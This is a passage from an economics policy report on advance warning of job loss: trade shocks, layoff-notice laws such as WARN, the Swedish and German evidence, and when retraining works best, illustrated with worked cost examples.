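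The US government knew that the industry was in trouble. Baicker and Rehavi report that clothing and textile workers made up 35% of those certified for TAA in the 1990s, although the two industries employed less than 1% of American workers by 2001. But TAA could not train people who still had their jobs, so it did not help workers any earlier even though the end of the quotas was announced ten years ahead.

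The best evidence on what happened to workers comes from Denmark. In *Workers Beneath the Floodgates* (2018), Hâle Utar followed people who had worked in textiles and clothing in 1999. Only some of their employers made goods that quotas protected from Chinese competition, so Utar could compare workers within one industry. When the quotas on Chinese goods ended, workers at the protected firms earned less and spent less time in work. Many moved into services, but how well their pay recovered depended on their skills, and workers whose training was specific to manufacturing had more trouble. Utar's earlier study, *When the Floodgates Open* (2014), found that the protected firms lost sales and cut jobs.

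These causal estimates show that removing the quotas still did harm despite the warning, even in a country with relatively small losses after displacement. They don't measure how much the warning helped, because every firm in the industry had it, and anyone who used it to leave before 1999 is missing from the worker study. The warning was also shorter than it looks, because China could benefit from the phase-out only after joining the WTO in December 2001. The first Danish quotas on Chinese goods ended a few weeks later, and the rest ended three years after that.

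### Wages that moved before the tariffs did

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) gives better evidence on how people respond to a warning. It took effect in 1994 and removed some US tariffs on Mexican goods at once and others over a decade or more. By 2000, workers in some places had lost their tariff protection, while workers in others still had it but knew it would end. In a 2010 working paper, *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA*, Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren compared wage growth in these places using census data from 1990 and 2000.

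Where tariffs had fallen, blue-collar wages grew much more slowly, even for service workers whose own jobs faced no competition from imports. Where tariffs were due to fall but had not yet, wages rose relative to what would otherwise have been expected. Hakobyan and McLaren attribute this rise to people leaving early or no longer moving in, which made the remaining workers scarcer while the factories were still protected.

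If that is right, the warning helped even some workers who did not act on it. But the evidence compares places that also differ in other ways, and a wage gain before the tariff cut does not show that workers were better off after it. The mechanism also depends on workers' willingness to move. After 2000, manufacturing workers in areas exposed to Chinese imports became less likely to take jobs elsewhere, so a similar warning might have helped them less.

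### Would there have been jobs to train for?

Earlier training does little good where there are no jobs afterward, which is a strong objection in the case of the China shock. In the 2025 estimates, growth in other sectors replaced only about 60% of the lost manufacturing jobs by 2010, and the 2021 estimates show no gain in the share of adults working outside manufacturing. If 100 retrained machinists compete for 60 vacancies, training mainly changes who gets them, and starting it a year earlier does not add vacancies. Autor and colleagues (2021) suggest promoting job growth in areas where many people are out of work, citing research that found new jobs raise employment more in such places.

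The later recovery only partly answers the objection. Jobs outside manufacturing grew quickly after 2010, and graduates took about 60% of them, which suggests that qualifications mattered. But a short vocational course taken in 2002 would have prepared a worker poorly for a job that appeared in 2014, given that TAA's gains faded.

But the shortage of jobs was worse in some areas than others. In areas with more graduates, new jobs eventually more than replaced the lost ones. This is only a correlation, since such areas differ in many ways, but it means that many displaced workers lived within reach of growing employers. Training can also help people leave. Leibenluft notes Hyman's finding that TAA participants were more likely to change industry and to move to areas with better prospects, in contrast to the general pattern in exposed places. Starting training earlier could have spared these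 workers months without pay.

The objection applies equally to training after layoffs, when even more of a town's workers may be looking for jobs at once. It is a reason to check local demand before paying for a course and, in a place like the furniture district around Hickory, North Carolina, to fund new jobs or help with moving as well. Nobody has compared these combinations in areas hit by Chinese imports, either before or after layoffs.

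## Does advance notice of a layoff leave workers better off?

Textile workers had ten years' warning that the quotas would end, but the warning did not tell them when, or even whether, they would lose their own jobs. A layoff notice does tell them, though usually only weeks or months ahead. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where longer notice spared workers some time without a wage and led to better-paid jobs at first. American studies also link notice to less joblessness, but their evidence is weaker. There is no good evidence from either country of a lasting gain.

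### Searching while still employed

Workers with notice can look for their next job while still drawing a wage, so they are under less pressure to accept a poor offer. They can also put off large purchases or, as Costello and Stewart point out in *Impact of Layoff Notices on Household Debt and Reemployment*, borrow before their income stops.

Advance notice hurts the employer, because a worker who is about to leave spends time on job applications and has less reason to work hard. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2025) sets out this trade-off in a simple model. The working paper, *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (2024), explains the model in more detail.

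The model has two periods, and the wage is fixed for both. At the start, the firm learns whether the worker's output will fall so far in the second period that the job is no longer worth keeping. The worker doesn't know. If the firm gives notice, the worker searches and slackens off, and first-period output drops by a share α of its normal value y. The worker gains σ, the value of a better chance of a job and of better pay in it. Notice therefore raises total output when

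*σ > αy*

Without a legal duty, the firm never gives notice, because it would pay the whole cost and only the worker would gain. With a legal duty, the firm picks the cheapest of three options: giving notice, paying the worker to do without it, or delaying the layoff and keeping an unproductive job going.

Suppose notice would cut a worker's output by $2,000. If the worker would gain $3,000 from notice, a buyout would cost the firm more than giving notice, so it gives notice. If the worker would gain only $1,000, the firm pays $1,000 in severance instead and saves $1,000. Both results are efficient, and waste arises only when the firm finds it cheaper to delay. This reasoning holds only if the firm has the cash for a buyout, and Cederlöf and colleagues found signs that firms short of cash don't pay severance.

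### What longer notice did in Sweden

Swedish law requires one to six months' notice, depending on length of service. Many collective agreements for white-collar staff in private firms add six months for workers over 55 with ten years' service. Two otherwise similar colleagues in the same layoff can therefore get very different amounts of notice if one is just under 55 and the other just over.

Cederlöf and colleagues used official records of layoffs involving five or more workers between 2005 and 2016. They compared white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 on either side of the age limit of 55. They excluded bankruptcies because the agreements don't apply to them. Workers' recorded characteristics did not change abruptly at 55, and employers did not appear to time notices around birthdays, so the comparison supports a causal interpretation.

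Actual notice rose by 2.6 months at the age limit, from 6.7 months. It rose by less than six partly because not everyone over 55 qualified and some workers took money instead. Severance went up by about half a month's pay. (A more flexible age trend cuts the jump in notice by about a month, which the researchers put down to errors in the recorded dates.)

Workers entitled to longer notice stayed at the old firm 1.3 months longer, which is only half of the extra notice, because many left before their notice ended. They also spent almost 1.3 months less without work, so they started new jobs at about the same time as workers with shorter notice. Longer notice let workers do more of their searching while still being paid, but it did not speed up the search.

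Workers with longer notice also found better-paid jobs. Those just over the age limit took a pay cut of 6.1% in their first new job, compared with 9.3% for those just under it. About nine-tenths of that difference came from people who moved directly to a new job within six months and found better-paid work. But the advantage disappeared within two years, partly because workers with shorter notice moved on to another job sooner.

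In the calendar year after notice, the workers with longer notice earned 11% more than those with shorter notice. From the second year on, there was no visible difference, and annual earnings were still about a quarter below their level before the layoff. Longer notice reduced the early loss but left the long-term loss, which Jacobson and colleagues measured in Pennsylvania, roughly unchanged.

### Notice against severance pay

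Workers over 55 got both more notice and more severance, so comparing workers by their own age alone can't distinguish the effects of the two. Cederlöf and colleagues therefore also used the ages of the others in the same layoff. When many of them were over 55, their younger colleagues got larger severance payments too, presumably because unions bargained for everyone at once. The two effects can be separated because a worker's own age mainly affects notice, while colleagues' ages affect severance.

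| Outcome | One more month of notice | About one more month's pay in severance |
|---|---|---|
| Time without work over two years | 0.6 months less | 1.5 months more |
| Pay in the first new job | 1.7% higher | No significant change |

The severance estimate is surprisingly large compared with an earlier Austrian finding that two months' severance added only about ten days without work. But Austrian severance was compulsory, while the Swedish estimate is for people who agreed to take money, probably because they expected little from searching on the job. The Swedish estimate also depends on the assumption that older colleagues affect a worker only through the layoff package. A longer spell without work isn't always harmful, since someone in their late fifties with savings may have welcomed it.

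Notice seems to have worked better because people search more effectively while they still have a job. An extra month of notice reduced contacts with the public employment service by 8.7%, yet workers found jobs just as fast and at higher pay. Across three methods, the same amount of searching led to 12% to 29% more jobs for employed people than for unemployed people.

### What it cost employers and the economy

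The cost estimates need stronger assumptions. Cederlöf and colleagues compared firms that made layoffs of similar size but owed their workers different amounts of notice because of the workers' ages and years of service. From the firms' revenue, they estimate that a worker's output fell by about 37% during notice, with estimates ranging from 28% to 46%. To estimate the cost of delaying layoffs, they studied firms with two rounds of layoffs a few months apart and compared the last workers laid off in the first round with the first laid off in the second. Each month of delay cost about 29% of a month's earnings.

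| Effect of the longer entitlement, per worker | Months of pay |
|---|---|
| Higher earnings, not counting severance | +1.16 |
| Lower output during notice | −0.49 |
| Layoffs delayed too long | −0.38 |
| Net effect on production | +0.29 |

The standard error on the net figure is 0.35, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.4 months' pay to a gain of about one month's pay. The gain to workers is much better established than the gain to the economy. The net figure also leaves out any jobs that firms don't create because notice makes layoffs more expensive. Tomer Ifergane modelled that effect for Israel in a paper for *The Effects of Advance Layoff Notice*, a 2024 American Economic Association conference session. In the model, notice discouraged hiring, but Ifergane still concluded that Israel uses too little notice.

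The Swedish results apply to a narrow group of well-paid white-collar workers in their fifties, mostly with long service, who lost their jobs in group layoffs at solvent firms. Cederlöf and colleagues warn that such workers may gain more from notice than others do. These workers would have had almost seven months' notice anyway, so the study measures the effect of extending notice from about seven months to nine. Going from no notice to two months, the change that matters most in the United States, could have a larger or smaller effect.

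### How little notice Americans used to get

In the 1980s most American workers got far less than that. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Plant Closing* (1986), a report for Congress, used a federal survey of closures and mass layoffs in 1983 and 1984 at workplaces with at least 100 employees. Thirty per cent of these workplaces gave blue-collar workers no individual notice, and another 34% gave two weeks or less. Blue-collar workers got an average of two weeks' notice at unionised workplaces and two days' elsewhere. When Atari, the video game maker, dismissed nearly 600 people in 1983, security guards escorted them out of the plant the same day.

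The Office concluded that notice helped workers, although much of the benefit depended on services that started promptly. Notice of a few months rarely saved a plant, but it did seem to help unions bargain. In a study of California closures between 1979 and 1983, unions won a special severance package in less than 10% of cases when they had under three weeks' notice, and in 80% of cases when they had more than twelve weeks. This is a correlation, and employers willing to give long notice may also have been more willing to pay severance.

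Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act in 1988, and it took effect in February 1989. It requires private employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff or of a closure that eliminates 50 or more jobs at a site. A layoff counts as a mass layoff if it affects at least 500 people at a site, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. An employer can therefore lay off 300 of 1,000 people at a site without notice, even though laying off 50 of 150 would require it.

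Employers can give shorter notice after a natural disaster or a change in business circumstances they could not foresee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, the Labor Department can write regulations and offer non-binding guidance, but no agency enforces the law, so workers have to sue in court. An employer that loses owes up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, and may owe a civil penalty of $500 a day.

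Early research found that the WARN Act had changed little. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, argue that this research covered too short a period. In the Displaced Worker Survey, a federal survey of people who have recently lost jobs, the share with at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9% in 1990–91 to about 20% in 1992–93 and stayed there. A third of employers were at first unaware of the rules or unsure what they required, and workers filed few lawsuits before 1991. The share rose in every region, as one would expect from a federal law, but because the law applies nationwide, there are no unaffected states for comparison.

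Even so, four out of five displaced workers still go without a month's written notice. Notices under the act cover only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs and discharges, according to Fallick, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes*. (That total includes people dismissed for misconduct, and some employers give notice without having to, which helps explain why the survey figure is so much higher.)

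States have tried to fill the gap with their own notice laws. Fifteen had them by December 2025, and at least four had passed new or tighter rules that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025). New York raised its requirement to 90 days in 2009, which increased the median notice there from about 60 days to about 90. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counts three states that make employers disclose AI's part in layoffs. These disclosures could make the filings a source of data, but they don't give workers more time. California's version leaves the 60-day period unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a summary by the law firm Littler.

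### Did American workers find jobs sooner?

Most American studies use the Displaced Worker Survey to compare people who had notice with people who did not. This comparison can mislead because employers choose whom to warn. The 1984 and 1986 surveys also did not separate written notice from a worker's own hunch of a coming layoff. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) summarises the older findings. Ruhm (1992), using the better 1988 survey, found that written notice reduced joblessness modestly, with gains concentrated among women, non-white workers and heads of household in areas of high unemployment. Addison and Portugal (1992) found that it helped mainly white-collar workers. According to Fallick and colleagues, notice in both studies let some people avoid unemployment altogether but did little to shorten it for the rest.

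A newer study, Bhagia's *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023), finds much the same pattern. It uses surveys from 1996 to 2020 to compare workers who had more than two months' notice with similar workers who had one to two months. Over the first 12 weeks, the rate of leaving unemployment was 7 percentage points higher for workers with longer notice, mostly because more of them went directly into another job. After that, the remaining workers with longer notice left unemployment more slowly than those with shorter notice. Bhagia's explanation is that, with longer notice, the workers who find jobs quickly had already left the group.

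Bhagia also estimates how much unemployment itself makes a job harder to find. The rate at which people leave unemployment falls by 43.6% over the first five months. About a quarter of that fall occurs because the people who find jobs quickly are the first to leave, and the rest is a decline in each person's own chances. If so, a worker who avoids those months of unemployment also avoids a real decline in their chances of finding a job. Both results depend on the two groups being alike after adjusting for age, job, pay and other recorded traits.

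Malik and Rabier tried to get round the selection problem by using seven states that adopted notice laws between 2003 and 2019. In a sample of 17,086 displaced workers, the laws raised the share with long notice, meaning at least 30 days, by about 4 percentage points. (Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski saw no such rise in three large states, but an effect that small would be hard to see in one state's data.)

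The standard method for estimating the effect of notice from this result gave an absurd answer, a fall in joblessness of more than 70 percentage points, because the laws affected notice for so few workers. An alternative method, which gives more weight to workers whose notice probably depended on the law, put the fall at 5 to 6 points. The estimate for workers with no education beyond high school was about 9 points, but it is less certain. Estimated effects on later earnings were small and imprecise.

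The 5-to-6-point estimate is plausible, but it is close to what a simple comparison of workers with and without long notice shows, and the states' laws are a weak test of it. If a law gives long notice to 4 more in every 100 displaced workers, and 6 in 100 of those workers avoid a jobless spell because of it, the law helps about one displaced worker in 400. A survey of this size could not directly detect an effect that small. Among workers with at least 30 days' notice, 85% still had a jobless spell, compared with 89% of the others.

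Better evidence may come from payroll records, which Fallick and colleagues have matched to about 20,000 WARN notices. They plan to compare workers just above and just below the law's size limits. This comparison is reliable only if employers don't choose the size of a layoff to avoid the rules. Preliminary Canadian evidence described in the Upjohn Institute's *Strategic Firm Behavior and Worker Outcomes under Advance Notice Regulations* suggests that some employers do.

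### What employers feared

Employers told the Office of Technology Assessment that giving notice of a closure would drive away customers, lenders and key staff, and so bring on the closure. The Office found little sign of this, though one forest products company had run short of workers before it could shut a plant in an orderly way. No one could point to a firm that had lost its customers, but one manager said his company might cut credit to a business that announced a shutdown. The firms with the most to fear were underrepresented in this evidence, because notice was mostly voluntary and they had no reason to give it.

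Canadian experience is a better guide because employers there often had to give notice. The Office interviewed three American forest products companies with Canadian subsidiaries. The Ontario subsidiary, which had to give notice, reported no difficulty, and the two in British Columbia gave it by custom. All three parent companies strongly opposed a notice law in the United States.

The fear of losing key staff is better founded. In Sweden workers used only half of their extra notice before leaving, and those who leave first may be the hardest to replace. Leaving early can also benefit the worker. *Displaced workers, early leavers, and re-employment wages*, a study of wage records, found that people who left distressed firms early earned more in their next job. Firms can pay a few essential people bonuses to stay, or withhold severance from anyone who leaves before the closing date. Withholding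 severance is cheaper for the firm, but it penalises workers for taking a job when they find one, which defeats much of the purpose of notice.

Managers who spoke to the Office gave a more optimistic account of productivity than the Swedish data support. One, whose company had sold or closed plants employing 25,000 people, said output rose in the last months at every plant he had closed, and a sawmill in British Columbia broke production records. The Swedish estimate is more convincing because it covers many firms, while these accounts come only from firms that chose to talk about their closures. Still, a sawmill crew may well react differently from an office where half the staff are applying for other jobs.

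False alarms are a drawback of advance notice that received little attention in the 1980s debate. Fallick and colleagues found that many WARN notices are never carried out in full. A worker who leaves after such a notice may give up a job that would have lasted, and people who have seen one false alarm may ignore the next notice.

Many employers would rather pay workers than give them notice. A bill that the House of Representatives narrowly rejected in 1985 would have let them do so, and WARN's back-pay rule has a similar effect because a firm can skip notice and pay workers for the 60 days instead. This payment is in effect severance, which in Sweden lengthened time without work and did not raise pay. The Swedish workers had agreed to exchange notice for severance, so those with the most to gain from notice could refuse, but workers have no such choice when the employer decides alone.

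Some firms give notice but excuse workers from their jobs for part of it. In 1982 an oil-tool manufacturer gave six months' notice and let workers spend up to 90 days of it looking for jobs full-time on full pay. This removes the problem of slack work and keeps workers formally employed, but the firm loses up to three months of each worker's output. No study has tested whether people search as well from home as they do while still going to work every day.

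## Do job-search help and training work better when they start sooner?

Longer notice let Swedish workers do more of their searching on full pay, but it did not help them find jobs faster. Job-search advice and training are meant to speed up the search, and governments could offer both during the notice period. The best trial of early advice found that it made no difference, although similar advice does help people already out of work. Starting long training courses early helps people who would otherwise search for a long time but holds back those who would soon have found work.

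### Advice before the job ends

German workers must register with the employment agency three months before they expect their job to end, or within three days of learning the end date if they have less notice. Homrighausen and Oberfichtner used this rule to run a randomised trial that comes close to directly testing whether timing matters (*Do Caseworker Meetings Prevent Unemployment?*, 2024).

The trial covered 10,555 people who registered at four of Germany's 156 local agencies between May and December 2018, at least a month before their job was due to end. Software randomly assigned each person to an early or a late group. Call-centre staff tried to book the early group a meeting with a caseworker straight away. They told the late group that a meeting would follow shortly before unemployment began. The meetings usually took 30 to 45 minutes. The caseworker discussed the worker's profile,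 gave advice on searching and looked through vacancies with them. Nobody had to attend while still employed.

Within 60 days, about half of the early group had met a caseworker, compared with 22% of the late group. Among people who left their job within six months and met a caseworker, the first meeting took place 31 days before the job ended in the early group and 2 days before in the late group.

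| Over the year after registration | Late offer | Difference with early offer |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least one meeting | 50% | +15 points |
| Number of meetings | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| Days on unemployment benefit | 53 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Days in work | 281 | +0.3 (not significant) |

About 43% of people in each group became unemployed within the year, and earnings did not differ significantly between the groups. The early group had more meetings as well as earlier ones, so the trial did not test timing alone, but neither change seems to have helped.

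Part of the explanation is that about 40% of the extra meetings went to people who turned out not to need them. These people, some 42% of participants, were still with the same employer six months later, often because a fixed-term contract had been renewed. But the early offer also didn't help those who did lose their jobs. In a survey of about 630 of these workers, 78% of the early group had actively looked for a new job while still employed, compared with 82% of the late group, and those who looked spent about seven hours a week on it in both groups. Only about one participant in ten answered the survey, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

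The trial could have missed a small positive effect. Its margin of error runs from 3.6 fewer days on benefit to 2.8 more. Because the early offer added only 0.3 meetings per person, a meeting that saved five days would have lowered the average by just 1.5 days. For people who lost their jobs, the margin is about five days either way. The participants also differed from the typical worker who loses a job in a plant closure. Almost 60% had started on fixed-term contracts, and they were better educated than most people who register. Someone who has spent 20 years in a steelworks and no longer knows how to apply for a job might get more out of an early meeting.

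Germany changed its law before the results were available. Since 2022, agencies have had to offer everyone a meeting when they register, which is roughly what the early group got.

### Advice with obligations attached

An earlier German trial tested a stricter measure, an "integration agreement" that sets out what a jobseeker must do. A person who breaks it while drawing unemployment benefit can lose the benefit for 2 to 12 weeks. Van den Berg, Stephan and Uhlendorff (2025), in *Do Early Active Labor Market Policies Improve Outcomes of Not-Yet-Unemployed Workers?*, studied 6,674 people who registered in 2013 while still employed. Caseworkers were supposed to have half of them sign the agreement at their first meeting and the other half only after six months of unemployment.

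Four months after registration, the share of participants in work was about 3 percentage points higher in the early groups. The gain came from the half of participants whose predicted risk of unemployment, based on their records, was high. In that half, early signing raised employment by 5 percentage points from a base of 42%. By six months the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the lower-risk half gained nothing at any point. Some participants also filled in a job-search plan before the first meeting, but this had no effect on its own.

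Many caseworkers ignored the assignment. Only about 40% of the early groups signed before becoming unemployed, compared with about 20% of the late groups, so the trial probably understates the effect of signing early. But the researchers compared several outcomes on several dates, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. An earlier report on the same trial found no average effect on total outcomes over the first year.

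The two trials' results are consistent if obligations matter more than information. *The Effects of Unemployment Insurance Caseworkers on Job Search Effort* (Schiprowski, Schmidtke and colleagues, 2024) found that meetings alone increased the time unemployed Germans spent searching only on the day of the meeting. Search time may also have risen on other days when the jobseeker signed a formal agreement, but the researchers call that evidence only suggestive.

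### Advice after the job ends

Advice has a better record once people are out of work. Homrighausen and Oberfichtner cite several randomised trials in which job-search help got unemployed people back to work sooner. They compare the result of their German trial with a Swiss study by Amelie Schiprowski, which used caseworkers' unplanned absences between 2010 and 2012. When an absence cancelled a meeting, the jobseeker stayed unemployed 12 days longer. The true effect of a meeting is probably larger, because another caseworker stepped in about half the time. The effect also depends on the caseworker, according to the Selten Institute's *Lack of support prolongs unemployment*. If the extra meetings in the German trial had worked as well as the Swiss ones, the early group would have spent about four fewer days on benefit, just outside the margin of error.

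Two randomised trials tested help in the first weeks of unemployment. The New Jersey experiment offered 8,675 people job-search help, in some cases with training or a cash bonus for finding work quickly. On average, they drew benefits for 0.6 weeks less than a control group (Leigh, 1990, *Does Training Work for Displaced Workers?*). In Switzerland, prompt and intensive counselling raised re-employment among jobseekers aged 45 to 54 but not among those aged 55 or over.

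*Mandatory integration agreements*, by van den Berg, Hofmann and colleagues, reports another German trial, which varied when people signed an agreement. Some signed on becoming unemployed and others about three or six months later. Signing early made people more likely to find work within a year, mainly those with poor prospects. This is good evidence for helping people soon after job loss, at least where the help comes with obligations.

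It is not clear why a meeting should work after job loss but not a month before it. Homrighausen and Oberfichtner suggest that one reason is that caseworkers can check up on people who draw benefits, which they could not do in the trial. People may also be overconfident at first and take advice only after some rejections. Workers who still have a job have less time, and some feared that taking time off for a meeting would hurt their chances of being kept on.

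Some of the gains from job-search help also come from people taking jobs that other jobseekers would have gotten. Even so, an agency with a fixed number of caseworkers would probably do better to see people soon after they lose their jobs than to offer everyone a meeting beforehand.

### What a course costs before it pays

Unlike brief advice, training can delay a return to work (the lock-in effect). *The dynamics of training programs for the unemployed* (Osikominu, 2021) cites a review of more than 200 evaluations of job-search help, training and similar programmes. The programmes' average effect was close to zero in the first year and became more positive after two years.

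A made-up example with realistic numbers shows how the timing of a course matters. Two workers could each take a six-month course that leads to a job two months after it ends. The job pays €2,140 a month, 7% more than the €2,000 they could earn without the course. Without the course, one worker would have found a job after 5 months and the other after 12.

| | Quick finder starts work after | Quick finder's wages over five years | Slow finder starts work after | Slow finder's wages over five years |
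|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 5 months | €110,000 | 12 months | €96,000 |
| Course at once | 8 months | €111,280 | 8 months | €111,280 |
| Course after six months, if still out of work | 5 months (no course) | €110,000 | 14 months | €98,440 |

The quick finder gives up three months' wages, or €6,000, and then earns €140 a month more. Making up the loss takes 43 months in the new job. After two years the quick finder is still €3,760 behind, so the course would look like a failure in a study that ended then. After five years the quick finder is €1,280 ahead, which is less than the €5,850 that a long course cost in Germany.

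The slow finder gains over €15,000 from starting training at once but only about €2,400 from starting six months later. If nobody can identify the slow finders at the start, training everyone at once covers the cost of the courses within five years only when at least about a third of the workers are slow finders. After six months it is clear who they are, but most of the benefit of training them is gone.

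The example assumes that the course helps both workers equally and that the wage gain lasts. It leaves out unemployment benefits. It also leaves out job stability, which may be the larger gain.

### Short courses, long courses and the date they start

Osikominu's 2013 study of German programmes compared short courses in job search with long courses in occupational skills. It measured how quickly people found work, how long they kept it and what they earned.

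| | Short course | Long course |
|---|---|---|
| Typical planned length | 4 weeks | 201 days |
| Effect on time unemployed | 3 weeks less | About 3 months more |
| Still in the first new job after five years | 22%, against 17% without the course | 29%, against 20% without the course |
| Effect on first-year earnings | None | 7% higher |
| Cost of the course | €560 | €5,850 |

Short courses had no noticeable lock-in effect, and they reduced time out of work more when people started them earlier in their unemployment. Long courses delayed work least for people who had little chance of finding a job soon, such as the long-term unemployed. So an early start seems to help with short courses, while long courses delay work less if the agency waits to see who needs them.

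Biewen, Fitzenberger and colleagues (2014) also studied German training in *The effectiveness of public-sponsored training revisited*. They found a marked lock-in effect at first, followed by gains in employment and earnings when people enrolled after some time out of work. They also found that the estimates can change considerably with the data and methods. For instance, comparing trainees with people who have been unemployed for a different length of time can make training look much worse than it is.

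Neither study assigned start dates at random. Both instead adjusted for differences in people's records, which is a better method than relying on the simple link between early enrolment and earnings among TAA trainees. They also measure something slightly different from the effect of moving a start date. People who start a course in month six may gain from it even if waiting did them no good. In the example, the slow finder gains from the late course but would have gained far more from the early one.

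Osikominu argues that the best time to start depends on why a person can't find work. If a worker's skills were already obsolete at the layoff, long training should begin early. If skills fade only slowly, long courses make more sense for people who have been out of work for some time. A typesetter whose trade has disappeared should therefore start long training early, while a bookkeeper whose firm went bankrupt probably doesn't need it right away.

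Promising a course in advance can also make people slower to leave unemployment. A British programme for unemployed people under 25 began at fixed dates, so participants knew when their job-search training would start. In the month before, they became less likely to leave unemployment, which cancelled out about 40% of the gain in the first month after it started. If displaced workers react in the same way, a course promised during the notice period could lead some of them to put off their search. In Denmark, however, a general expectation of future training shortened unemployment by about two and a half weeks, apparently because some people wanted to avoid being sent on a programme.

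### Programmes that began around the layoff

Sweden's job security councils are the best-known example of help that starts in the notice period. The one evaluation with a comparison group found no significant effect on time unemployed, at least for blue-collar workers. Within six months, 65% of white-collar participants had a new permanent job, compared with 38% of blue-collar participants. The OECD links the gap to the more intensive help the councils give white-collar workers, but these workers may also find jobs faster without help.

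The evidence for the Austrian Steel Foundation is stronger. Austria's state-owned steel firms set it up in 1987, when they were cutting thousands of jobs. Laid-off workers who joined spent six weeks planning a new career, and most then went into full-time training or education. They stayed for 18 months on average and could draw unemployment benefit for up to three years, later four. The firms paid part of the cost, workers who kept their jobs gave up a small share of their wages, and trainees deposited half of their severance pay.

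Only 12% of eligible workers joined the Foundation. *Evaluating an Innovative Redundancy-Retraining Project* (Winter-Ebmer, 2001) compared them with 15,293 others who had left the same firms and become unemployed. In the five years after leaving the Foundation, trainees worked about 45 more days a year than this group. Winter-Ebmer then tried to correct for workers choosing whether to join by using differences between firms in how many laid-off workers joined, which probably reflected how well each firm had publicized the program. The estimate rose to 70 to 80 extra days a year, and pay grew by 6 to 7 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

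This comparison is fairly credible if the firm people came from did not affect their later prospects in other ways. But the count of working days for trainees starts only after they left the Foundation, so it leaves out the lock-in effect. The gain over five years totals 350 to 400 days. The trainees had spent about 550 days in the programme, during which some of the comparison group were already back at work.

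The study also can't separate the effect of the early start from that of everything else the Foundation offered. Winter-Ebmer (2006), in *Coping with a structural crisis*, credits the shared financing and the mix of counselling, job search and recognised qualifications. Earlier information might have raised enrolment, since many workers complained that they heard about the Foundation late or not at all.

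American demonstration projects of the 1980s used a wider range of comparisons. The Downriver programme near Detroit began in July 1980, three months after a car-parts plant closed. It offered a four-day job-search workshop, followed by training for about 60% of participants. The evaluators compared eligible workers with workers from other closed plants. According to Leigh, the programme raised the share of time in work by about 20 percentage points at the first plant and 6 at the second. At a third plant, which joined later, the estimate was negative but not statistically significant. The evaluators thought the plants probably differed in ways they had not measured, so these results are not reliable.

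In a Buffalo project, the estimated gains were larger for workers who got help later, which goes against the case for early help. One group had been out of a job for more than a year on average when the programme began, and another for about eight weeks. The estimated gain in time employed was 33 percentage points for the first group and a statistically insignificant 11 points for the second. For the first group, the project drew lots to decide which workers from six plants to invite, but only 16% of those invited took part. The second group had no lottery and came from a wider range of employers. The results suggest that help can still work after a long wait, but they don't show that late help works better, because the groups were selected so differently.

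Texas ran the most credible of these projects. It randomly assigned 2,192 displaced workers to receive either no help or a programme of mostly job-search help with some training. In *Back to Work: Testing Reemployment Services for Displaced Workers*, Bloom (1990) found that women who took part earned $1,148 (34%) more over the following year, and men earned $673 (8%) more. Almost all the men's gain came soon after they entered the programme, and the women's gain shrank over the year.

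Texas also tested in Houston whether men did better if they were offered training as well as job-search help. They did no better than men offered job-search help alone, and the package with training cost about three times as much. The training may have failed to help partly because the college offered courses in trades such as air-conditioning repair to laid-off professionals from the petrochemical industry. Starting sooner would not have made those courses suit them better.

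### The OECD's advice to start early

The OECD recommends starting help during the notice period whenever possible and says that early services "can be quite effective". Because rigorous evaluations are lacking, it relies largely on the experience of officials in the nine countries it reviewed, who were convinced that early help works.

The stronger studies that the OECD cites mostly concern help after job loss. In Canada, for example, employment and earnings rose more when displaced workers got help sooner after losing their jobs. This finding supports starting help soon after job loss, but it is a guess that starting during the notice period would work even better. The OECD wrote its chapter in 2018, before results were available from either German trial of help before unemployment, and those results give that guess little support.

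The OECD's proposals go beyond the individual meetings that these studies tested. In Ontario, officials respond to a large closure by opening a temporary centre at or near the workplace, where workers can get help with finding a job, managing money worries and choosing a course. Finland entitles people under notice to between 5 and 20 days of paid leave to look for work. Group sessions at the plant could also reach people who would never visit an employment office, and they cost less per person than individual meetings. None of these measures has been rigorously evaluated.

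The case for early help is strongest for cheap measures, such as telling everyone at the plant what is available and registering them before they leave. Individual advice before the layoff makes more sense for workers at high risk of unemployment than for the whole workforce. A long full-time course is hard to combine with a job, so most workers can't realistically start one until they are laid off. Even then, it mainly suits those whose skills are no longer in demand.

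## What happened when programmes offered retraining before layoff?

Several governments have paid for courses that begin before a layoff, and some have also paid the trainee's wages. Few workers in threatened jobs have used these schemes. In the United States the classes clashed with people's shifts, and in France most employers did not want to name the jobs at risk. Even a popular scheme would train some people who would never have lost their jobs.

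### How many trainees have to be at real risk?

Training someone who then keeps the same job is a form of deadweight. A programme that trains workers only after a layoff avoids this cost, so training before a layoff has to help displaced workers enough to make up for it.

Let q be the share of early trainees who would lose their jobs. Early training costs c_E per person and is worth b_E to a worker who loses the job. Late training costs c_L and is worth b_L. If late training reaches only displaced workers, the net gain per worker in the original group is

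*Early: q × b_E − c_E*

*Late: q × (b_L − c_L)*

Early training is therefore the better choice when

*q > c_E ÷ (b_E − b_L + c_L)*

Suppose each course costs $10,000, and a displaced worker gains $30,000 from early training and $20,000 from late training. If workers who keep their jobs gain nothing, early training has the larger net gain only when more than half of the workers trained would lose their jobs. At a plant where 50 of 100 workers will lose their jobs, training all 100 early costs $1 million and brings gains of $1.5 million, while training the 50 after layoff costs $500,000 and brings gains of $1 million. The net gain is $500,000 either way. If 80 workers will lose their jobs, the net gain from early training is $600,000 larger than from late training, and if only 30 will, it is $400,000 smaller.

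The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Share who must be about to lose their jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
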